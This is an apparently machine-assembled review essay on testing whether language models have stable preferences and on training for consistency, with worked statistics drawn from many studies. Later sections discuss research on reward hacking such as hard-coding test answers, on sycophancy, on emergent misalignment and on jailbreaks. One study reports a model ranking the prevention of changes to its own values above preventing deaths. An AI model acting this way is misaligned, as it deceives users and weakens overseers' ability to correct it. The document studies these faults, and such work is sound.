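A model that gives the same answer to every wording of a question may still be responding to something other than its meaning. For example, the models that Liu and colleagues trained on survey answers mostly kept their answers when the instructions changed, but reversed them when the order of the options was reversed. To show a stable preference, a researcher has to change more than the wording. The table uses the earlier question about compulsory voting to illustrate seven tests, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to pass.

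| Test | Example | Explanation that a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen paraphrases | "Should the law require people to vote?" | The model learned answers to particular wordings |
| Reversed or relabelled options | "No" comes first, or letters replace numbers | A habit of choosing one position or label |
| Negated question | "Should voting be voluntary?" | A habit of answering "yes" or "no" |
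| Short and long answers | An essay on compulsory voting | A view that exists only in forced choices |
| Stated view and choice in a scenario | Advice to a minister drafting an election law | Repeating a principle without applying it |
| Changed context | The same choice while writing a news article | An answer that belongs to one setting |
| Coherence across many choices | Compulsory voting against dozens of other policies | Separate answers with no common ranking behind them |

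### Wording, option order and negation

Post-trained assistants can make the same choices when a prompt is paraphrased but different ones when its options are reordered. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave six assistants 30 tasks, such as choosing between a $50 fruit basket at a farmers' market and a $45 one at a chain store. They later tested three new paraphrases on two tasks, and most outcomes stayed the same, with occasional variation in GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They also tested three new orders of the options on two tasks, and the choices of all six models changed substantially. A study that only paraphrased these prompts would therefore have found the models' values stable, though two tasks per test are too few to show how common the problem is.

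Negation tests for a habit of giving the same word whatever the question. Let z₁ be the log-odds of "yes" to a question and z₂ the log-odds of "yes" to its opposite. If the habit adds the same amount to both, then

preference = (z₁ − z₂) / 2 and habit = (z₁ + z₂) / 2

Suppose a model answers "yes" with 98% probability when asked whether voting should be compulsory, and with 90% probability when asked whether it should be voluntary. The log-odds of "yes" are 3.89 and 2.20. Half their difference, 0.85, is the preference for compulsory voting, and half their sum, 3.04, is the habit of answering "yes". Without the habit, the model would favour compulsory voting with a probability of only 70%.

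People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that this effect is about 10% and tests five assistants for it. The English part of the test has 3,394 questions about legal texts. Each assistant first chose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", then answered "yes" or "no" to questions about the first option. All five rejected the first option more often when asked a plain yes-or-no question than when choosing between the two names, by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

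The published counts for "Do you disagree?" do not fit that conclusion. Answering "no" to this question means accepting the first option, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model originally rejected that option. Llama-3.1-8B originally accepted the first option 2,915 times but answered "no" only 1,390 times. All five models shifted in this direction, so they became more likely to reject the statement even though doing so required a "yes".

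Llama-3.1-8B also answered "yes" to "Do you agree?" 2,279 times and to "Do you disagree?" 2,004 times. The total exceeds the number of questions by 889, so the model must have answered "yes" to both for at least 26% of them. The same calculation gives minimums of 20% to 30% for three other models and no minimum for GPT-4o. Random sampling may explain some of these contradictions, but a researcher cannot assume in advance whether a model tends to answer "yes" or "no".

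### Short answers, long answers and scenarios

A user can predict little about a model's essays or advice from a preference that appears only when the model picks an option. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values expressed in short and long answers by base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Every action had labels for the values it served, such as honesty or privacy, and the researchers used these to score 301 values by how strongly they seemed to drive the choices. For long answers, each model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in its own order of preference, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

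The two sets of scores correlated very weakly in the base models. Post-training improved the correlation modestly overall, but it remained weak. Post-training did not reliably help in comparisons between long answers of different lengths on survey topics such as crime and automation.

Even the modest improvement may not mean that the models' values became more alike across formats. Noise weakens the correlation between any two measures:

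observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Reliability is the correlation between two repeats of the same measure. If the true correlation is 0.5 at both checkpoints but training raises the reliability of both measures from 0.4 to 0.8, the observed correlation doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Nair and Wang found that repeated long answers became more alike after post-training, so this sharpening could account for some of the gain.

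The results also do not single out preference training. Mistral-7B, which had only instruction tuning, remained inconsistent, but so did OLMo-7B, which had DPO.

A model's stated principles can also differ from its choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions with ten paraphrases each, and scenarios in which the model had to choose between two actions. They compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it acted on that principle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, the difference for GPT-4.1 was 1.

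Some of these differences are not contradictions. One general question is whether people value looks over financial success in a partner, while in the scenario the model plays "Peter" and chooses between two women. A model could answer that most people value money more and still pick the more attractive woman for Peter. In another pair, the general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, and the model must then choose "she" or "he" for a nurse. A fairer pair is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and whether a car should swerve into one pedestrian to avoid five, because the answer to the first question largely settles the second.

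### Utilities fitted to hundreds of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the main case that language models have stable preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders and usually running each prompt ten times.

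To test whether one ranking lay behind the choices, they gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in 69% of cases. The fitted utilities then have to predict choices that were not used in the fit. This is a demanding test, since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs but have only 500 means and 500 variances.

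The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by MMLU. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. The preferences partly carried over to free answers. When asked an open question, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

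Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed with the form of the prompt. They translated the prompts into six other languages, added typos, reworded the question, changed the option labels and put unrelated software code before the question. The utilities remained highly correlated across these variations. Sharpening cannot explain this result, because multiplying every utility by five leaves a correlation unchanged.

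Greater confidence can explain part of the fall in cycles. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes and follows that ranking in 60% of its pairwise choices, so that its sampled choices form a cycle 24% of the time. If training multiplies the log-odds of following the ranking by five, the 60% rises to 88% and cycles fall to about 10%, although the ranking is the same. More capable models were also more confident, so their choices would have looked more coherent for this reason alone.

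The option order still mattered when a model had no clear favourite. On close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because counting such answers as 50–50 improved the predictions. A habit of choosing one letter would produce the same results, since it would decide close comparisons and rarely change clear ones. Either way, the model has little preference between the two outcomes, but a test that always used the same order would record a consistent preference.

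### Changing the task around the choice

A correlation across 500 outcomes can stay high while many close comparisons change. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) shows this by varying the context of the choice. Five models compared pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. They could reason briefly before choosing.

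In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as how cool their people are or how democratic they are. For Llama 3.3 70B, the choices differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts (37%). Paraphrasing produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 cases (10%), and changing the sampling temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). About 5% would be significant by chance, so paraphrasing had little effect here, while context had a large one.

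A second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. The broad order held across contexts, with saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above owing it. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. With the school essay prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions, but it did so for none of them with the news, Reddit or neutral prompts.

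The implied exchange rates between outcomes also shifted. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Estimation error inflates this ratio, and the average ratio between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55. Even so, Trhlik and colleagues give good reason to treat a model's broad ordering of outcomes as fairly stable and its exact trade-offs as dependent on the task. They also found that the prompt with no task often gave unusual results, so it is not a neutral baseline.

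### One ranking, several or none

Asking for amounts of money instead of choices makes coherence harder to achieve. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models descriptions of a customer's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. One kind of question asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. Another asked how much the price of offer Y would have to change to make it as attractive as offer X. If the answers are consistent,

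price change = (value of Y − price of Y) − (value of X − price of X)

For example, suppose the model estimates that the customer would pay up to $300 for flight X, which costs $250, and up to $380 for flight Y, which costs $350. X is then the better deal by $20, so Y's price would have to fall by $20 to match it. If the model's answer is instead that Y could cost $30 more and still match X, its first valuation favors X and its second favors Y.

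No single set of values fitted all the answers of any model. Answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%. With the best fit, typical errors were 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments but 19% to 45% for hotels. The models were estimating a customer's preferences, so this is evidence about the coherence of their judgements more than about any preferences of their own. Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question, so their results cannot show whether the answers differed because of the wording or because one kind asked for an absolute value and the other for a price change.

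Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model whose choices are incoherent may be switching between several rankings, each of which is coherent. For example, a model that follows the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times out of three. A group of voters can have circular preferences in the same way, even when no individual voter does.

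One study tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items, covering jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The models' choices contained inconsistencies that random noise around a single ranking could not explain. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. Such inconsistencies remained when the wording and order of the prompt were fixed, so sensitivity to those features did not cause them.

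Allowing up to five rankings usually predicted unseen choices at least as well as allowing only one, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But a model with several rankings may not have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one, which looks like factual confusion. Multiple rankings also do not explain every inconsistency, since Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas and its choices still failed the test. Chawla and colleagues have no independent evidence, for example from the models' internal states, that the rankings exist.

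Another intermediate view is that some preferences recur across prompts but vary in strength. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two numbers, baby names or invented city names. They used 50 paraphrases of "Which do you prefer?" and presented the options in both orders. All five models favoured larger numbers (in 70% to 79% of comparisons) and baby names that were more popular in 2020 (65% to 75%).

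Wording accounted for about 1% to 20% of the variance in outcomes, and some paraphrases strengthened a preference while others weakened or reversed it. For example, imperative prompts seemed to make models favour the option that came first. Position alone could also determine most choices, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name it was shown 82% of the time.

A result from Blumer and colleagues suggests that coherent choices can be poor evidence of a preference. They measured the share of a model's choices that contradicted the ranking that fitted them best. For numbers, the share was one third when the prompt asked which number the model would "personally fancy", but only 0.2% when it asked which number the model "would put first". The choices under the second prompt were probably so coherent only because the model took it as a request to sort the numbers by size.

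### Objections to the tests

People would also fail many of these tests. They agree with survey statements too readily, and how much they say they would pay depends on how the question is worded. Perfect consistency is therefore too high a standard for having a preference. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that people are inconsistent, but they did not put their questions to people, so they cannot tell whether models are less coherent than the customers they stand in for. Human inconsistency matters less when the question is what training changed, because the natural comparison is then with the earlier checkpoint rather than with a person or an ideal.

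Some changes to a prompt also justify a different answer. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what it expects the user to want in that setting, and Trhlik and colleagues could not separate such expectations from a change in preference. A researcher can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand which changes should matter. Swapping options A and B should not affect a view about voting, but a car's best course may depend on whether it would hit one person or two. It would also help to ask the model, in the same context, both what it would recommend and what it predicts the user wants to hear.

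A stock refusal can be perfectly consistent without expressing a preference. A model that answers every political question with "There are good arguments on both sides" will do so when the question is paraphrased or negated, and when it is asked for an essay instead. Post-training could easily produce this behavior, since Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT on data with many refusals made a model much more neutral about immigration.

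Forcing a model to choose prevents it from giving a stock answer, but can make the lack of a preference look like noise. Chawla and colleagues report that models often declined to choose and sometimes said they were picking at random.

A neutral answer can be a considered position or a stock reply. To tell which, a researcher can include questions on which neutrality would be strange, such as whether slavery should be legal. Reporting how many answers take a side and calculating consistency separately for those would also help.

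### What each explanation predicts

Most of the studies above tested only finished models. Only Nair and Wang compared base models with their post-trained versions, and none of the studies followed a model from its SFT checkpoint through preference training. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, but they used SFT and aimed to install particular preferences. They found that coherence rises with capability by comparing different assistants, so this result cannot show which stage of training produced the coherence. They suspect that shared pretraining data made the models' utilities similar. If so, some preferences may exist before post-training begins.

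Running the tests on both checkpoints would distinguish between the main explanations for a gain in consistency. The table shows the results expected from the later checkpoint under each explanation, assuming only one applies.

| Explanation | New paraphrases | Options reversed or relabelled | Question negated | Long answers and scenarios | Most distinctive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | Gain remains | Same view | Answer reverses, view stays | Same view, unless the context gives a reason to change | Gain appears on questions without a right answer |
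| Better knowledge | Gain remains | Same fact | Answer reverses, fact stays | Same fact | Accuracy rises, with little gain on questions of opinion |
| Sharpening | Samples usually agree more, but top answers do not | As many changes of top answer as before | As many contradictions between top answers as before | Match may look closer because there is less noise | Gain disappears at a temperature that restores the earlier confidence |
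| Response habit | Gain remains | Choice follows the position or label | Same word, so the view reverses | Gain disappears | Same letter or word on unrelated questions |
| Learned format | Gain remains in the trained format | Gain may shrink with unfamiliar labels | No more consistent than before, once answers are readable | Gain shrinks or disappears | Fewer unreadable answers, and a smaller gain in plain text |

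## What happens when consistency is itself the training target?

Training a model to be consistent usually raises its consistency score, but the gain can come from better answers, from learning particular wordings, from giving the same answer to every question, or from making an existing error more consistently. The best-controlled experiment shows that training on reworded prompts can remove most of the drop in performance caused by paraphrasing, at least in a narrow setting. But once a model has been trained to raise the score, a high score does little to show which of these explanations is correct.

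### Three ways to train for consistency

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on several wordings of each prompt, all paired with the same answer. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, compared this with ordinary SFT on the same number of examples. Ordinary SFT used one instruction per task with 100 inputs, and paraphrase training used ten wordings with ten inputs each. They tested the models on 56 other tasks and had GPT-4 judge whether pairs of answers agreed. For Vicuna-7B, agreement rose from 65% to 71% with ordinary SFT and to 78% with paraphrases. For Llama 2 7B, ordinary SFT raised agreement from 57% to 77%, and paraphrases added only two points.

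A second stage took Vicuna-7B to 83%. The model answered each wording and graded its answers against a reference answer, and training then raised the probability of correct answers relative to worse ones. This stage rewards correctness, although Zhao and colleagues call it consistency alignment.

Other methods reward agreement directly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) adapts GRPO for systems that look up documents before they answer. The model samples g answers to each of n paraphrases. The reward for answer j to paraphrase i is its average similarity to all the answers to the other paraphrases:

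rᵢⱼ = 1/((n − 1)g) × Σ_{u≠i} Σₘ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ)

BLEU measures similarity here by how many short word sequences two texts share. Training then raises the probability of answers that receive a higher reward than the other answers to the same paraphrase. When the correct answer is known, the reward can include a term for accuracy.

Without that term, the reward favours whichever answer is already most common. In the earlier example about compulsory voting, the original model favoured "yes" under every wording but the fifth. If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for an answer to one wording is that answer's average probability under the other four. For the fifth wording, this is 0.60 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no". "Yes" also has the higher expected reward for the other four wordings, so training pushes the model towards "yes" under all five. The result is a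 common shift with perfect agreement, and the reward never depends on whether "yes" is right.

A third group of methods trains a model to treat an altered prompt like the original. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired plain questions with versions in which the user favours a wrong answer. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the current model answers the plain question, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same response to the altered one. Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal activations instead. Its loss is

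average over layers and positions of ‖h(altered) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h₀ is the activations of the model before training, which stay fixed. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

Before training any models, Irpan and colleagues tested whether changing activations could reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view. When they copied the activations from the plain question into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the altered one, the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time instead of 49%. Both training methods then reduced sycophancy about equally well in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. BCT did so without lowering accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions.

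*Position* (2026), which argues for training on relations between answers, describes a general form for such methods:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × inconsistency

The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. A model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly consistent, so only the ordinary loss penalizes this behavior.

### RoParQ and its XParaCon score

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) builds a benchmark from multiple-choice questions that a model answers reliably in some wordings but not in others. Each question had three wordings: the original, a paraphrase by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered every wording with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if the model answered exactly one or two of its three wordings correctly in all eight orders. This left 10,274 of 31,610 questions, about 70% of them in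 mathematics.

The XParaCon score takes the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averages it over all questions, and puts it on a logarithmic scale:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A higher score is better, and each gain of 1 halves the spread. Choi fine-tuned models to restate a question, paraphrase it, and check that the same option still fits before answering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on general knowledge rose from 2.186 to 2.629, so its average spread fell from 22 percentage points (2^−2.186 = 0.22) to 16 (2^−2.629 = 0.16). For comparison, a question has a spread of 24 points if the model gets two wordings right under all eight orders and the third under only four, and 18 points if it gets the third right under five.

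The way Choi chose the questions probably exaggerates this improvement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also the model that filtered them, so the benchmark contains the questions on which that particular model was uneven. Almost any change to its weights would make some of those questions less uneven, just as students picked for one unusually bad exam tend to do better on the next. The two models that took no part in the filtering improved less:

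| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | Spread | Mathematics: accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.781 → 0.798 | 0.220 → 0.162 | 0.738 → 0.685 | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.697 → 0.735 | 0.158 → 0.138 | 0.344 → 0.405 | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.802 → 0.821 | 0.139 → 0.132 | 0.942 → 0.951 | 0.045 → 0.035 |

The spread on general knowledge fell by 26% for Llama, 12% for Mistral and 5% for Qwen. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, and the opposite happened with Mistral. Judged by XParaCon score alone, the change in Llama would be the better one.

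The comparison is also between each fine-tuned model and the same model before fine-tuning, so part of the gain could come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions, or from the habit of reasoning before answering, rather than from the paraphrases.

### A control run with robot policies

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, ran the control that such a comparison needs. They studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot from a camera image and a written instruction. Each released version had learned from only ten instructions, one per task, so every rewording was new to it.

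They trained the policy for 2,000 further steps on its existing demonstrations, with paraphrases in place of the original instructions. A control run used the same demonstrations, settings and number of steps, but kept the original instructions. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate drops when a paraphrase replaces the original instruction. A negative number means the policy did slightly better with the paraphrase. LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial are two sets of ten tasks.

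| Policy | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Spatial, phrasings withheld from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 36.8 | 38.0 | 28.0 |
| Control, original instructions | 43.6 | 32.0 | 26.4 |
| Trained on reworded instructions | 4.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The control, which received equal training without paraphrases, separates their effect from that of further training. Extra training alone might make the robot's movements more reliable under every instruction, or tie the policy more closely to the ten familiar sentences. On LIBERO-Goal, the control's performance drop under paraphrase was still 43.6 points, so the improvement comes from the paraphrases. On LIBERO-Spatial, training on paraphrases reduced the drop by 40 points, but the control's drop also shrank by 6, so 34 points of the improvement are attributable to the paraphrases. A second training run on LIBERO-Spatial gave a similar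 result, with a drop of 2.0 points after training on paraphrases and 36.8 for the control.

A policy that ignored its instruction would also succeed equally often when the instruction was reworded. To rule this out, Li and colleagues gave the policy the instruction for a different task in the same scene, but still scored it on the original task. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, success under a wrong instruction was 0% both before and after training on rewordings. On LIBERO-Spatial, it was 2.4% before and 2.8% after. The policy therefore still depended on the meaning of its instruction. A stronger version of OpenVLA failed the test on a third set of tasks, where it fetched the original task's object 96% of the time even when the instruction named a different one.

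Adding an explicit penalty for inconsistency to training with paraphrases made no measurable difference. Language models are trained on far more varied wording than a policy with ten instructions, so they probably have less to gain from paraphrases. The control design still applies directly to language models. The wrong-instruction test does too, because a language model's answer should change when the question does.

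### Seven methods on models with known faults

Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways:

- Reward hacking: the model exploits loopholes in how a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the answers to a test.
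- Emergent misalignment: after training on narrow harmful examples, such as risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers on other subjects too.
- Sycophancy: after training on conversations in which it confirms users' correct arithmetic, the model also confirms wrong arithmetic.
- Spurious correlation: the model judges restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue, such as a mention of the ambience.

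They applied seven methods, which enforce agreement between samples, answer formats or prompts, and not only between paraphrases. Besides ACT and BCT, there were five methods that generate new answers for the model to train on:

| Method | Answers used for training |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three sampled answers, judged by average log-probability per token |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers from different decoding procedures, as ranked by a second model |
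| Multi-view consistency | Plain answers that match the model's answer in at least one other format (step-by-step reasoning or JSON) |
| Self-refinement | The model's own revision of a first draft |
| Self-rewarding | The model's answer, preceded by its own score for it from 0 to 5 |

The next table shows how often the fault became rarer across all seven methods, and the average change in its frequency in percentage points. The last column shows a control in which the model trained on a single greedy answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection.

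| Fault | Runs with a reduction | Five answer-generating methods | ACT | BCT | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually decreased, and sycophancy usually increased. The direction of these changes is more reliable than the averages, because results varied widely between runs. Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their totals for the four faults add up to 682.

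The large reductions under ACT and BCT should be interpreted cautiously, since some of the models may have stopped exploiting loopholes because they had lost most of their general ability. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other methods scored about 52%.

The sycophancy result seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Africa and Mani explain that the starting models differ. An ordinary model usually answers the plain question honestly, so training it to match that answer removes the user's influence. A model that is already sycophantic often gives a sycophantic answer to the plain question too, so training it to match that answer copies the fault.

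Earlier post-training appeared to protect against this. The five answer-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but the average change in the Instruct version was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani credit RLHF, but the Instruct version had also gone through SFT, so the comparison does not show which stage helped.

The results also varied with model size. In all ten runs at 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment decreased. These runs used a single seed, so they mainly show that results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

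### When does choosing the best answer amplify a fault?

Several of these methods sample k answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that the effect of this selection on the fault depends on how η(s), the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault, changes with s. If η never falls as s rises, selection makes the fault at least as common as before, and a larger k never makes it rarer. If η never rises with s, the reverse holds.

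Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and a fault appears in 30% of the high-scoring answers and 10% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer then has the fault 20% of the time. If the highest-scoring of four answers is chosen, the probability that at least one scores high is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94, so the chosen answer has the fault about 29% of the time. If the two rates are swapped, this falls to about 11%. If both rates are 20%, choosing by score doesn't change how often the fault appears, however many answers there are.

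In most of the experiments, η was nearly flat. In one typical case, the rate of reward hacking stayed between 47% and 56% from the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to the highest. Training changed a lot, even though selection should have little effect when η is this flat. Generating one answer per prompt, which leaves nothing to select, worked about as well as choosing among up to 16.

Africa and Mani conclude that much of the effect comes from retraining a model on its own outputs, which shifts its overall distribution of answers. On emergent misalignment and reward hacking, the control did about as well as most of the methods, which supports this conclusion. Retraining does not explain the whole effect, though, because diverse decoding and BCT reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control did.

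For sycophancy, they argue that selecting or revising answers adds to the problem, because average sycophancy barely changed in the control. The evidence for this is weaker. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, close to the 25% for the seven methods. In direct comparisons, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than the control. The control also used greedy decoding, whereas most of the methods sampled at random.

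They attribute the difference between the faults to sycophancy being more uniform than reward hacking. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, so comparing samples does not remove it. Reward hacking took many forms, and when an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model answered the same prompts, their answers diverged about ten times as much as they did for sycophancy. Agreement between two models is only indirect evidence of how stable a fault is within one, but the explanation fits the voting example, where rewarding agreement strengthens whatever is already common.

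Africa and Mani found the same problem when they chose answers with a separate reward model, as many developers do in post-training. Sycophancy did not decrease in 18 of 20 runs, though the average increase was only 1.5 points.

### What a score is worth after training on it

A high consistency score is useful evidence of a stable preference when models that have one are more likely to score high than models that don't. Suppose 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second would score high. A high score then multiplies the odds of a stable preference by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If developers train on the score until 95% of the first kind and 90% of the second score high, a high score multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, which makes it very weak evidence of a stable preference.

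In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained four base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, with several prompt templates for each dataset, then tested them on 11 datasets with new tasks and templates. One training method penalized differences between a model's output distributions under different templates, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. For both Llama models, it produced the lowest divergence of any method on the training templates, but the advantage disappeared on the new tasks and templates.

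The link between divergence and robustness was also weaker on the new templates. Across training methods, lower divergence correlated with steadier scores for individual examples at 0.71 on the training templates but only 0.13 on the new ones. These values are rough because each comes from only a handful of methods per model.

A second measure failed in a similar way. Sadrieh found that models tended to be more accurate when their internal representations of the same example under different templates were closer together than their representations of different examples. He then trained two small models to widen this gap directly. The gap grew from 0.21 in one model and 0.08 in the other to 0.61 in both, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points in one model and 4.4 in the other, and their answers were no more consistent across templates.

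Sadrieh found that different prompt templates pushed 57% of the weights in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in opposite directions during training. His most successful method for making answers consistent picks the stronger direction for each weight and averages only the updates that agree with it, without training on a consistency score. On new tasks, this roughly halved the variation between templates in the two smallest models, but somewhat reduced accuracy in one of them. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which he trained with LoRA. Mixing templates at random gave the best accuracy in three of the four models but did not reliably make answers more consistent.

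Researchers therefore need to evaluate a consistency-trained model with tests that the training did not include. New sentences from the same paraphrasing model are a weak test, and kinds of rewording left out of training entirely are a better one. Li and colleagues left out typos and odd capitalisation, and these still lowered the trained policy's score by 6.8 points. This was the largest remaining drop for any kind of rewording, although it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evaluation should also use a different scoring method from the training. The study that used BLEU to reward similar answers also had a language model judge whether the answers carried the same information, so shared phrasing alone could not produce the whole gain.

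Measuring correctness as well as consistency helps catch a model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase. Questions of opinion have no correct answer, so researchers can instead test the model by negating the question or reversing the options, provided that the developers did not train on those changes too. Developers rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to tell, so the safest test is a kind of rewording that researchers devise after the model's release.
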